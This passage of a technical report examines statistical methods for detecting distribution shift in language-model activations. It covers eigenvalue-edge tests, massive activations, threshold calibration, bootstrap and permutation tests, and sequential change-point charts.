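An operator can change either the threshold or the data. Changing the threshold keeps all the signal, but it requires knowing the distribution of lengths and the correlations between tokens. The correlations are much harder to estimate than the lengths, which are easy to measure, because B has as many rows as the window has tokens. The alternatives below alter the data so that a simpler threshold applies. They work best after rescaling with the reference covariance, because otherwise a few dominant directions determine what counts as long or extreme.

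Clipping replaces every value beyond some limit with the limit itself. It keeps independent entries independent and gives them finite moments of every order, which restores the Tracy-Widom law with a slightly smaller variance. Ding and Yang use a related cutoff in their proof and show that it leaves the largest eigenvalue almost unchanged exactly when their tail condition holds.

Clipping prevents a few extreme values from triggering an alarm, even if they are the anomaly. With a limit of 10 standard deviations, each clipped entry adds only 100 of the 5,793 needed to produce an outlier, so a change confined to one coordinate must appear in about 58 tokens. Clipping also doesn't solve the problem of long vectors, since a token with 58 coordinates at the limit still produces an outlier. Finally, clipping acts on the observed coordinates, but the theorem concerns the independent numbers behind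 them. These are the same only if the rescaling has separated the independent numbers from one another.

**Dividing each vector by its length** removes the scale ξ. In elliptical data with equal variances, this leaves only uniformly random directions, so the ordinary threshold is valid again. The test loses little sensitivity to narrow changes, because adding a variance of 2 in one direction hardly affects a squared length of 4,096. It can no longer detect a change that lengthens every vector by the same factor, but the operator can monitor the average length separately. Three tokens pushed far enough in the same direction can still produce an outlier, for the same reason that three copies can. Of these remedies, this one seems to offer the best tradeoff, though it does not address dependence between tokens.

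Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the window gives the sample correlation matrix. A single extreme entry then does no harm, because it also inflates the standard deviation that divides it. Li and colleagues proved that, for γ < 1, the largest eigenvalue converges to the Marchenko-Pastur edge if t³P(|x| > t) tends to 0, which is a weaker requirement than the fourth-power condition. The power of t drops to 8/3 for 1 ≤ γ < 4 and to 5/2 for 4 ≤ γ < 9.

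Outliers now come from collisions, in which several coordinates have extreme entries in the same vector. Two such coordinates become almost perfectly correlated or anticorrelated and act like a spike of 2. A collision of k coordinates gives an eigenvalue of k(1 + γ/(k − 1)), which at γ = 0.5 is 3.00 for two coordinates and 3.75 for three. With 3 degrees of freedom, the raw covariance had 32 entries beyond the threshold, but a collision large enough to matter occurs in at most about 2% of windows.

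That figure assumes independent coordinates. If extreme values tend to occur together, as in El Karoui's example of a stock market crash, collisions are normal and standardizing offers little protection. Li and colleagues also prove only that λ₁ converges, so their theorem does not give a Tracy-Widom alarm level. Standardizing also erases any change in the variance of a single coordinate, so it is suited to detecting changes spread over many coordinates.

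**Rank-based covariance** replaces each value with its rank among the values of that coordinate. Scaled to variance 1, the ranks lie between −1.73 and 1.73, so no single entry can produce an outlier eigenvalue, however heavy the original tails. But a vector with an enormous scale has extreme ranks in nearly every coordinate, which gives it three times the typical squared length. At γ = 0.5, that still produces an outlier eigenvalue at 3.00. Ranks also hide changes in the variance of individual coordinates, unless the operator ranks the live and reference values together. Because ranking is not linear, Σ no longer cancels exactly in the two-sample test.

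**Thinning** keeps only every k-th token. It is the only one of these remedies that addresses dependence, but it makes the test less sensitive. With ρ = 0.5, keeping every fourth token reduces the correlation between neighbours to 0.06. Most windows would still give a false alarm, because the edge is then 5.89 and the 5% alarm level for 2,048 independent vectors is 5.85. Keeping every eighth token solves that problem and leaves 1,024 vectors. The smallest detectable variance is then 3.00, compared with 2.16 for an operator who keeps every token and knows the correct edge.

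Thinning fails altogether for directions that stay constant throughout a conversation. The only safe choice is then to keep one vector per conversation, which reduces a window of 8,192 tokens from 20 conversations to 20 vectors. With so few, a direction would need more than 15 times its normal variance to stand out. It is usually better to keep all the tokens and set the alarm level by resampling whole conversations, which preserves the dependence within each one.

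## Measurements of activation spectra in trained models

Researchers have measured many properties of trained networks that bear on these assumptions, but few were studying distribution shift. Most wanted to compress models, store activations in fewer bits or understand how attention works.

### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Mingjie Sun and colleagues defined a massive activation as a coordinate whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025), Raman, Sharma and Zhang averaged measurements over 100 random samples of ordinary text and found that, in each of five models, the largest values in the early layers were in a few fixed coordinates of the first token.

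| Model | Largest value | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −328 | −303 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −301 | −275 |
| Llama-2-13B | −1,211 | −708 |
| GPT-2 | −450 | −389 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −9,057 | −5,757 |

If the other coordinates are roughly Gaussian, an activation 1,000 times the median magnitude is about 674 standard deviations. In the running example of p = 4,096 and n = 8,192, a single entry of 76 standard deviations is enough to produce an outlier eigenvalue. One massive activation would raise the largest eigenvalue to about 57, compared with an alarm level of 2.92. The window would need about 50 million tokens before that activation no longer produced an outlier.

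Massive activations are more predictable than the heavy-tailed noise that the theorems describe. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found that the three largest coordinates stayed the same across ten unrelated passages. But three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds had none of their top three in common, so an operator has to find the coordinates again for each newly trained model. McClendon and colleagues also warn that small models show the same pattern at lower values, which the cutoff of 100 would miss.

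*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found extreme values in Llama-2-7B on the first token and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. It is therefore safer for a monitor to identify these tokens by the size of their activations than by their position.

### How a few layers create them

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens, with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Each block adds its output to a running activation called the residual stream, so a large value persists until another block cancels it.

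Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values, and one or a few late blocks add values of opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, which has 64 blocks, these are blocks 4 and 62. The blocks in between typically change the affected coordinates 100 to 1,000 times less. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

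The feed-forward blocks that create these values act as amplifiers for one particular input direction. Let h be a token's activation after normalization, which rescales every vector to the same length. For the affected tokens, Sun and colleagues show that output coordinate k is approximately

hᵀAₖh,

where the matrix Aₖ depends only on the block's weights. In the affected coordinates, one eigenvalue cₖ of Aₖ is far larger than the others, so the output is close to cₖ(s·h)², with s the corresponding eigenvector. These coordinates share nearly the same s. A token that points along s therefore makes all of them large at once, in nearly fixed proportions. In the covariance matrix, they act as a single direction.

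An and colleagues attribute the outliers to softmax, the operation that makes each token's attention weights sum to one. This holds even when no other token is useful, so the surplus attention goes to the tokens with extreme values. But Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text, so future models may not have them. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak magnitude also depends on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the model's weights. The peak varied roughly as one over the square root of the weight-decay coefficient, so halving the coefficient would raise it by about 40%.

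### Shorter conversations can look like a shift

A window of 8,192 tokens drawn from 20 conversations contains 20 first tokens. If each has a value of 674 standard deviations in the same coordinate, together they add about 1,100 units of variance along that direction. The added variance depends on the number of conversations, which is unrelated to whether the inputs are unfamiliar.

The two-sample test removes the effect only if the live and reference data have similar conversation lengths. Suppose live conversations become a third as long, so the window contains 60 first tokens instead of 20. The variance along the first tokens' common direction triples. With 40,960 reference vectors, the largest eigenvalue of F would be about 4.4, above the alarm level of 3.754, even if the conversations were otherwise ordinary.

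Recording activations after normalization reduces the problem. Every vector then has length 64 at p = 4,096, before the layer applies its learned scaling. If nearly all of a first token's length lies along one direction, that token adds only 0.5 units of variance there, less than the 0.707 needed to produce an outlier. Two such tokens add 1 unit and produce an outlier at 3.00, while 20 produce one at about 11.5. Raman and colleagues found that the learned scaling can also create new outliers.

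A simpler solution is to leave these tokens out of the covariance and monitor them separately. This does no harm to the model, because the monitor works on a copy of the activations. When Raman and colleagues set massive activations to zero inside Llama-3.1-8B, at the output of the feed-forward blocks that create them, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.9 to more than 21,000. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

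### One dominant direction or many

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved how much a single long vector must concentrate the spectrum. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The leading direction's share of the total is then at least

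(M + αR)/(M + R).

This total is a sum of squares computed without subtracting the mean, but subtracting it would barely change the contribution of one very long vector. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, if the first token's activation vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, this share is at least 90.9%, whatever the other tokens contain.

The measurements closely match this bound in the middle layers of Pythia-410M. An experiment on Llama 3 8B shows that the first token causes the concentration. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward block adds to that token, then measured the entropy of the spectrum, which is zero when the spectrum is concentrated entirely in one direction. The entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits, but fell to 0.02 bits in the unmodified model.

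The same effect could explain the single direction that dominates Pythia-160M's middle layers. If the researchers ran each of their 88 articles through the model as a single text, first-token activation vectors about 96 times as long as the rest would be enough to make one direction dominate.

Some models spread their variance more widely than others. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) studied 25 models and counted how many principal components it took to explain between 50% and 95% of the variance. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the number fell sharply in the middle layers, where very few components explained even 95%. It declined gradually in Llama, Gemma, OLMo-2 and BERT. The sharp drop coincided with extreme activation values. Activations reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed around 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

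The Llama figure is far below the 300 that Raman and colleagues found in a closely related model, probably because Li and Subramani recorded activations only at particular words in a sentence. Input to Llama and Gemma normally begins with a start marker, which can carry the massive activation. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 normally have no such marker, so the first word can carry it instead. The choice of sampled tokens may therefore explain part of the difference between the models.

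Removing the exceptional tokens may make the Tracy-Widom law usable for a model with one dominant direction, but if variance declines gradually across many directions, the test must still use the edge calculated for unequal variances.

### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

Some coordinates have extreme values on most inputs, not just on a few tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for these in the last layers of eight models, using 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. They ranked the magnitudes of all activations and called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median magnitude was in the top 1%. They found from 4 outlier dimensions in OPT-13B to 38 in Qwen-14B, out of several thousand coordinates per model. On average, the values in these dimensions were 9 to 29 standard deviations above the mean magnitude.

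In most of the models, outlier dimensions help predict common words such as "the". Setting 36 outlier dimensions to zero, out of 5,120 dimensions in Pythia-12B's last layer, reduced its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random ones had almost no effect. Most of the last layer's outlier dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers, so a monitor can't use one list of outlier dimensions for the whole network.

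Subtracting the mean removes any constant value, however large, so an outlier dimension affects the eigenvalues only if it varies. In Pythia-12B, many outlier dimensions vary with how common the predicted word is. A change from conversation to computer code could therefore alter their means and variances simply because the mix of common and rare words differs.

### The spectrum beyond the top direction

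Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, measured the spectrum inside feed-forward blocks while training GPT-2 and Llama-style models with 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

which equals 1 if one direction holds all the variance and p if all directions hold the same amount. In GPT-2, most of the variance lay in a few directions before the block's nonlinear function and spread over more directions after it.

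Even the flatter spectrum was far from that of pure noise. In one GPT-2 variant with 125 million parameters, the participation ratio after the nonlinear function was about 200, whereas a feed-forward block in a model of this size usually has 3,072 coordinates. Sampling error also lowers the ratio, to p/(1 + γ) for pure noise, but noise would give a ratio of 200 only if the sample contained about 214 tokens, fewer than two of the 128-token sequences used in training.

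The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, also affects the spectrum. Jha and Reagen found that the Muon optimizer kept the variance of activations before the nonlinear function more equal across directions than the more common AdamW did. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, instead found that Muon concentrated more variance in the leading directions than Adam. These findings are compatible because the choice of recording point can matter as much as the choice of model, and Liu and colleagues measured the residual stream while Jha and Reagen measured activations inside the feed-forward block.

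Liu and colleagues also fitted power laws to activation spectra in models with up to 3.57 billion parameters. Beyond the leading directions, the j-th largest eigenvalue fell roughly as j^(−α), and α was between about 0.6 and 1 early in training. If α were 1 throughout the spectrum and p were 4,096, the largest eigenvalue would be 460 times the average. This ratio grows almost in proportion to p, but the Bai-Silverstein theorem requires the largest population eigenvalue to stay bounded.

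Such a spectrum also has no natural boundary between signal and noise. With 8,192 independent Gaussian vectors, the sampling error in the jth eigenvalue, if it is well separated, is about 1.6% of its value, and the gap to the next eigenvalue is about 1/j of its value. Roughly the first 60 eigenvalues could be told apart from their neighbours, and the rest would gradually merge.

The fitted exponents differed between models trained with different batch sizes (the amount of data per weight update), even when the models predicted text equally well. Changing the random seed affected them much less. A team that retrains a model with a new batch size should therefore collect a new reference sample.

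Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found that the main directions of the activations overlap with the directions of the weight matrices that depart from random-matrix predictions. Some of these weight directions have unusually small singular values, so the matrix shrinks activations along them. Gupta notes their related finding that fine-tuning refines a model in the directions with small singular values. A direction can therefore matter to a model even if the next layer barely amplifies it, and a monitor that keeps only the largest directions may miss relevant changes.

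### Pooled tokens hide their dependence

Both *NerVE* and *Spectral Lens* pool the tokens from many sequences and discard their order. Jha and Reagen call the resulting covariance "exact" because it uses every token in the batch. It is exact for that batch, but it estimates the population covariance less precisely if neighbouring tokens are similar. Correlated coordinates and correlated tokens both spread the spectrum, and their effects can't be separated using the spectrum alone.

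The first tokens violate independence because their vectors are nearly constant from one text to the next. Jha and Reagen found that deeper layers use more of their capacity for later tokens, so a change in prompt length could alter the covariance even after a monitor removes the first tokens.

The correlation between neighbouring tokens is easy to measure. After subtracting the mean and rescaling the activations to variance 1 in every direction, one averages

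xₜᵀxₜ₊₁ / p

over all neighbouring pairs. With the standing example's dimensions, independent tokens would give a value within about 0.0002 of zero, so even slight dependence would show. The operator should also compute this correlation separately for individual directions, because the average can hide a few that change very slowly.

Macocco and colleagues largely avoided the problem by taking one vector from each of their 50,000 non-overlapping passages. This would be a good design for a reference sample, although passages from the same document may still be related.

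### Fitting a noise edge for compression

In *RMT-KD*, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) use the Marchenko-Pastur edge to make networks smaller. They train a network until it reaches a target accuracy, then record one layer's activations on 10% of the training data. They estimate the noise variance from the covariance spectrum, compute the edge, and keep only the directions whose eigenvalues exceed the edge. They then retrain the smaller network to match the previous version's outputs and repeat the process for other layers.

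The method removed 81% of the parameters of BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers, and its average accuracy on three language tasks rose by 1.8%. It removed 48% of the parameters of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with a 0.7% gain. Only a few eigenvalues in BERT's embedding layer were above the fitted edge, while deeper layers had a larger fraction above it.

However, the edge depends on a quantile that the user chooses. The method first sets the noise variance to this quantile of the observed eigenvalues, then refines the variance by fitting the Marchenko-Pastur curve to the eigenvalue histogram. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, Ettori's thesis summary, describes the quantile as "a tunable parameter". A higher quantile raises the edge and removes more directions, and values around 40% to 50% gave the best balance between size and accuracy.

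The choice of starting quantile would matter little if a clear gap separated signal from noise, but it matters a lot when the eigenvalues decline smoothly. For example, if the 768 eigenvalues of a BERT layer fall as 1/j and γ is 0.1, starting from the 40% quantile keeps about 266 directions before any refinement. Starting from the median keeps 222, and starting from the 60% quantile keeps 177.

Even for pure noise, the median eigenvalue differs from the noise variance σ². At γ = 0.5 it is about 0.83σ², so using it as the noise variance would put the edge 17% too low. Gupta's procedure for weight matrices avoids this error by matching the observed median to the median of the Marchenko-Pastur law.

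The compression results show that a network can do without the discarded directions after retraining, but not that those directions contained only noise, since they could also have held redundant structure. Deeper layers have a larger fraction of eigenvalues above the edge, which may reflect useful features, as Ettori and colleagues suggest, or a more uneven background. In a shift test, moving the edge to get the best compression would change the false-alarm rate by an unknown amount.

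### Do activations follow the noise law?

Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, argue that the Marchenko-Pastur law closely approximates the spectrum of a short window of activations. Their detector uses the distance from that law, among other measures, to identify false statements and unfamiliar inputs. They give three reasons for the approximation:

- Layer normalization centres the activations and equalizes their variance.
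- Weight decay and Adam-style training make the coordinates only weakly correlated.
- The layers are wide enough for random matrix theory to be accurate.

The first reason is mistaken because layer normalization adjusts the coordinates within one token's vector, whereas the covariance matrix describes how each coordinate varies across tokens. If every normalized vector were either v or −v, all would have the same length, but all the variance would lie in a single direction. Many models, including Llama, also use a version of normalization that doesn't subtract the mean. They normalize only the input to each block, so the residual stream keeps its massive activations.

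The measured spectra contradict the second reason. In several models, a few directions dominate the middle layers, which would not happen in pure noise, and the remaining eigenvalues can follow a power law. EigenTrack also joins activations from several layers into one vector. Many of the joined coordinates should be correlated because the residual stream carries information forward through the layers.

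Width does not help if the tokens are dependent. For a 30-token window, about the length that EigenTrack uses, and a single layer of width 4,096, γ is 137. For independent noise, the Marchenko-Pastur law then predicts that the largest non-zero eigenvalue is only 41% larger than the smallest and 1.18 times the average. Because EigenTrack does not subtract the window's mean, a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of tokens would raise the largest eigenvalue to 3.9 times the average.

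Ettori and colleagues report that the spectra of false answers are closer to the noise law than those of correct answers. This difference does not show that either group is close to the law. They also hypothesize that normal activations have strong directions that noise lacks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the noise law approximates those activations well. The detector can still work, because it is trained on labelled examples and does not require the law to fit.

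Gupta argues that activation covariance is too uneven for the pure-noise null to apply. He bases this on earlier studies of outlier coordinates, not new measurements, but the results from Pythia, Qwen and GPT-2 support his claim. He recommends estimating a model-specific edge that allows for unequal variances, but warns that this makes the test "weaker and more fragile". Such an edge would correct for the uneven background but still assume independent tokens.

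All these spectra were measured on activations that had not been rescaled with a reference covariance. They are strong evidence against the pure-noise null, but they don't show whether rescaled vectors behave like independent noise, as the two-sample test requires. One could check this by splitting ordinary validation data by conversation, using one part to rescale the other, and comparing the resulting spectrum with the predicted one.

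## Setting the alarm threshold: calibration and repeated testing

A live window rarely matches its reference sample exactly, even when nothing important has changed. Suppose every activation variance in the standing example (p = 4,096 and n = 8,192) rises by 1%. All the eigenvalues also rise by 1%, so the edge moves from 2.914 to 2.943. This shift is about five times the Tracy-Widom scale, which measures how much the largest eigenvalue normally fluctuates, and more than 99% of windows exceed the 5% alarm level of 2.920. A rise of only 0.1% would double the false-alarm rate to 10%. The two-sample test is almost as sensitive. With 40,960 reference vectors, a 1% rise sets it off in about nine windows out of ten.

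For a spectral edge test, it makes more sense to treat these alarms as false and design the test to avoid them, even though they correctly detect a change in the covariance. A monitoring team wants to know about unfamiliar inputs, and a slightly different mix of conversation lengths could easily change the variance by 1%. The alarms also wrongly suggest that one direction stands out. A team that cares about overall scale should measure the total variance, where a 1% rise amounts to 41 standard deviations.

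One remedy is to divide the largest eigenvalue by the average eigenvalue. *Performance of Statistical Tests for Single Source Detection using Random Matrix Theory* (2009) derives this ratio as the likelihood-ratio test for a single signal in noise of unknown variance. Kobeissi et al. (2017) approximate its distribution with a Gaussian, which gives a simple formula for the threshold that they confirm by simulation. Dividing barely reduces sensitivity to narrow changes, because the average eigenvalue fluctuates by only 0.024%. But it cancels only changes that affect every direction equally. If half the directions gain 5% and half lose 5%, the average stays the same, the edge still moves by 0.010, and more than a third of windows set off the alarm.

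A more general remedy is to decide how much change is harmless and raise the threshold to allow for it. For Gaussian data, multiplying the two-sample threshold by 1.1 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% as long as no direction has gained more than 10% in variance. With 40,960 reference vectors, the threshold rises from 3.754 to 4.129. Variance along one direction must then increase by a factor of roughly 2.7, instead of 2.0, for the test to catch the change about half the time.

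### Computing the threshold from the reference spectrum

The right starting threshold depends on the data, and different methods of finding it produce very different values. The table compares these methods for the one-sample test with 8,192 live vectors. The paired features are those from the earlier example, where half the population variances are 1 and half are 4.

| | Pure noise | Paired features |
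|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue when nothing has changed | 2.91 | 9.30 |
| Threshold from the exact population spectrum | 2.92 | 9.32 |
| Threshold from the raw eigenvalues of 40,960 reference vectors | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| Threshold from shuffled entries | 2.92 | 7.30 |
| Threshold from bootstrapping the live window | about 5 | about 14 |

Dobriban (2015), in *Efficient Computation of Limit Spectra of Sample Covariance Matrices*, introduced Spectrode, a program that computes the edge and the rest of the noise spectrum for almost any population spectrum. The user supplies the population eigenvalues, the aspect ratio and a desired precision, and Spectrode returns the number of separate bands in the sample spectrum, their end points and the density within each band. Dobriban proved that the results converge to the correct values when the population spectrum consists of finitely many distinct values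 and γ is not 1. On his test problems, Spectrode was up to 1,000 times faster than the standard method at the same accuracy.

A team has only the sample eigenvalues of its reference to feed into the program, and sampling error has already spread them out. The program spreads them again, so it places the edge for pure noise too high. The edge comes out at 4.41 with 8,192 reference vectors, 3.28 with 40,960, and 2.955 with 409,600, which is still about seven Tracy-Widom scales too high. The test then gives few false alarms but misses changes. At a threshold of 3.28, a direction needs about 2.4 times its normal variance to stand out, compared with 1.77 times at the correct threshold.

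To correct for this, one can search for a population spectrum that would produce the observed eigenvalues. Dobriban describes methods by Ledoit and Wolf that compute the sample spectrum for one candidate after another, and suggests using Spectrode for the computation. The search has to be extremely accurate because the Tracy-Widom scale is only 0.2% of the edge. Comparing the live eigenvalues with the threshold also tests only whether they fit the reference spectrum, not whether the directions are the same.

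### Shuffling entries

A simpler approach generates the noise from the live data. Parallel analysis, a popular method for choosing the number of principal components, shuffles each coordinate's values among the vectors. This preserves the distribution of every coordinate but destroys the correlations between them. The version in *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) makes 19 shuffled copies by default and keeps the first component if its singular value exceeds the largest singular value of every copy. If the coordinates are independent, the original is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it ranks first 5% of the time.

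Shuffling therefore tests whether there is any correlation at all, not whether the correlations have changed. In the paired-feature example, it gives the same threshold as the naive formula, 7.30, and raises an alarm on every normal window. Like the Marchenko-Pastur edge, it is suited to counting components. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that parallel analysis finds the components that clearly exceed the noise, provided that the noise is independent between coordinates, the dimension is large, and each component affects more than a few coordinates.

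Shuffling can also hide weaker components, because a strong component adds variance to the coordinates it affects and shuffling turns that variance into extra noise. Dobriban's theorem therefore limits how strong the components may be. The direction that holds over 90% of the variance in Pythia-160M would be a severe case.

Shuffling keeps every individual value, so it accounts for isolated extreme entries, unlike the Tracy-Widom threshold. It does not account for long vectors, because it scatters their large values over many tokens. Individual values can have a large effect. In *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) shuffled the weights of a small image classifier at different stages of training. The shuffled weights of one layer had no eigenvalues beyond the noise edge while the classifier was performing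 well, but nine after long overtraining had ruined its test accuracy. Unusually large weights are the likely explanation, because shuffling had removed any pattern in the positions of the weights.

Prakash and Martin also warn against checking the fit to the Marchenko-Pastur law with an ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which assumes independent observations. Eigenvalues depend on one another, and the noise variance is estimated from the same data, so the nominal p-values are wrong. Prakash and Martin instead calibrated the check by simulating whole random matrices. For changes to a model's weights, Gupta recommends setting the alarm threshold by randomly shuffling the entries or flipping their signs.

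### Why the bootstrap fails near the edge

The bootstrap estimates how much a statistic varies by drawing n vectors from the sample with replacement, recomputing the statistic, and repeating this many times. It needs no theory of eigenvalues, but it fails badly for eigenvalues near the edge.

El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions*, tested the bootstrap on 1,000 simulated data sets per setting, each with 1,000 vectors and 999 resamples. For Gaussian noise of equal variance, the bootstrap overestimated the variance of the largest eigenvalue by a factor of 4 at γ = 0.1 and up to 60 at γ = 0.5. They also tested 95% confidence intervals for the largest population variance. For elliptical data with uniformly distributed scales and γ = 0.5, the intervals taken directly from the bootstrap percentiles never contained the true value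 when it was 3.1, although that is well above the detection threshold for Gaussian data. They contained it 10% of the time when it was 8.8 and 93% when it was 36.

Resampling with replacement inflates the largest eigenvalue because repeated vectors act like unusually long ones. El Karoui and Purdom describe this as turning Gaussian data into elliptical data. A resample of 8,192 vectors leaves out about 37% of the originals and usually includes at least one of them six or seven times. In pure noise, this raises the largest eigenvalue from 2.91 to between 4.6 and 5. A team that set its threshold in that range would miss even a fourfold increase in variance, which produces an outlier at 4.67.

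The bootstrap does work for a few population eigenvalues far above the rest. Yao and Lopes (2022) showed in *Rates of Bootstrap Approximation for Eigenvalues in High-Dimensional PCA* that the bootstrap's error is at most of order r/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where r is the total variance divided by the largest population eigenvalue. For pure noise in the standing example, r/√n is 45, so the bound is too large to be useful. If one direction holds 92% to 93% of the variance, as in Pythia-160M, r is about 1.1, and r/√n is about 0.012 for a window of the same size. An operator could therefore bootstrap the variance along such a direction, but not the edge of the remaining spectrum.

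Another option is to estimate the population eigenvalues and simulate fresh data from them, which avoids repeated vectors. *Bootstrapping spectral statistics in high dimensions* (Lopes, Blandino and Aue, 2019) develops such a method for statistics that sum over all the eigenvalues. For the largest eigenvalue, simulation would have the same problem as Spectrode, because both need an accurate population spectrum.

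### Exchanging whole conversations

A permutation test avoids most of these problems by exchanging data between the reference and the live window:

1. Compute λ₁ of F, the matrix that compares live with reference variance.
2. Pool the conversations from both samples, then deal them out at random into two new groups with the same numbers of conversations as before.
3. Recompute λ₁, and repeat until there are 99 shuffled values.
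4. Raise an alarm if the original value is among the five largest of the 100.

The null hypothesis is that the live and reference conversations come from the same distribution. If this is true and the conversations are independent of one another, every way of dividing them into live and reference groups is equally likely, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. This bound holds however the tokens within a conversation depend on each other, and even with heavy tails and long vectors. Shuffling individual tokens would not guarantee it, because that would break up the conversations.

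This method comes closer than the others here to testing what a monitoring team wants to know. It has three main drawbacks. Each repetition requires a new covariance matrix for each group. The test has little power when the live window contains only a few conversations, because one unusual conversation can then dominate λ₁ whichever group it is assigned to. Finally, conversations may not be independent, for instance if the same user starts several. In that case, the operator should exchange all of a user's conversations together.

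The permutation test also detects harmless differences, such as shorter conversations, because its null hypothesis is that the reference and live data come from the same distribution. Choosing reference conversations similar in length to the live ones would help.

A version that needs less compute calculates λ₁ in advance on held-out validation windows. If the live value exceeds the values from all 19 of 19 such windows, the p-value is 1 in 20. Continuous monitoring requires a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower, which takes at least 999 windows, or 8.2 million tokens.

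### A thousand windows

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 50 false alarms in 1,000 windows. If the windows are independent, the first comes after 20 windows on average. An operator can keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 windows to 5% by using the Bonferroni correction, which divides that 5% by the number of tests to give a rate of 0.005% per window.

In theory, correcting for a thousand tests raises the alarm level for pure noise only from 2.920 to about 2.940, because the tail of the Tracy-Widom law falls so quickly. The smallest detectable variance rises from about 1.77 to 1.86. A harmless 1% increase in overall variance moves the edge further, to 2.943, so a small calibration error can matter more than a thousand repeated tests. The correction is harder when the threshold comes from data, because estimating a rate of 0.005% directly would take about 20,000 held-out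 windows.

### Charts for a continuous stream

A monitor can also update its window with every new vector instead of waiting for a fresh batch. Xie, Xie and Moustakides (2018), in *Sequential Subspace Changepoint Detection*, studied this using the largest eigenvalue of the most recent n vectors, and measured the average run length before a false alarm and the delay in detecting a real change.

Successive windows share all but one vector, so their eigenvalues are highly correlated and false alarms come in clusters. A threshold that ignores this is too high. Xie and colleagues compared three thresholds for windows of 200 vectors in 10 dimensions:

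| Target average run length, in vectors | Correct threshold, from simulation | Tracy-Widom, ignoring overlap | Formula allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.633 | 1.738 | 1.699 |
| 10,000 | 1.661 | 1.763 | 1.713 |
| 50,000 | 1.722 | 1.816 | 1.744 |

An operator who used the Tracy-Widom threshold to aim for a run length of 5,000 would get more than 50,000 and would detect real changes later than necessary. The formula that allows for overlap gives a closer threshold, but it is still too high, so simulation is safer.

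For comparison, Xie and colleagues used CUSUM, the standard procedure for detecting a change in a stream. If the new direction u is known, CUSUM keeps a running score

Sₜ = max(Sₜ₋₁, 0) + (uᵀxₜ)² − d

and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The constant d lies between the normal variance along u and the variance after the change, so the score stays near zero before the change and climbs afterwards. No procedure with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay.

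Their own method, Subspace-CUSUM, estimates u as the top eigenvector of the n vectors that follow xₜ. This makes the estimate independent of xₜ but delays every decision by n vectors. In simulations with 5 dimensions, windows of 20 vectors and a direction whose variance doubled, Subspace-CUSUM always had a shorter detection delay than the largest-eigenvalue chart, and its advantage grew with the average run length. Exact CUSUM was faster than both.

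These delays assume the worst possible data before the change, which for the eigenvalue chart means a window full of zeros. Xie and colleagues warn that simulations with ordinary data before the change can make the chart look better than exact CUSUM, which it cannot be under the worst-case measure.

The advantage of Subspace-CUSUM probably does not carry over to language models. In *First-Order Optimal Sequential Subspace Change-Point Detection* (2018), Xie, Moustakides and Xie proved that the delay of Subspace-CUSUM approaches that of exact CUSUM as the average run length A grows. The ratio of the two delays is approximately

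1 + √((p − 1) / (2 ln A)).

With p = 5 and A = 5,000 vectors, the ratio is about 1.5. With p = 4,096, A must reach around 10⁸⁸⁹ vectors before the ratio falls to 2. The method also needs windows longer than (p − 1)ℓ/(ℓ − 1)², where ℓ is the new variance relative to the noise. If the variance doubles (ℓ = 2) at p = 4,096, the window must be longer than 8,190 vectors, about twice the minimum for the largest-eigenvalue test.

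The detection delay is much shorter when the direction of the shift is known. For a doubling of variance and an average run length of a million vectors, the formula for exact CUSUM gives a delay of about 90 vectors, regardless of dimension. A team that can name specific directions to watch should therefore monitor them separately.

Both papers assume that the noise has equal, known variance before the change. *A spectral approach for online covariance change point detection* (2026) instead compares each new window with a reference sample, using all the eigenvalues of F. *Monitoring for a Phase Transition in a Time Series of Wigner Matrices* (2025) tracks the largest eigenvalue through a sequence of random matrices, including covariance matrices. It scales the statistic by fluctuations in the same data instead of a theoretical value (self-normalization), which makes the monitor less sensitive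 to some modeling errors.

### False alarms in other drift monitors

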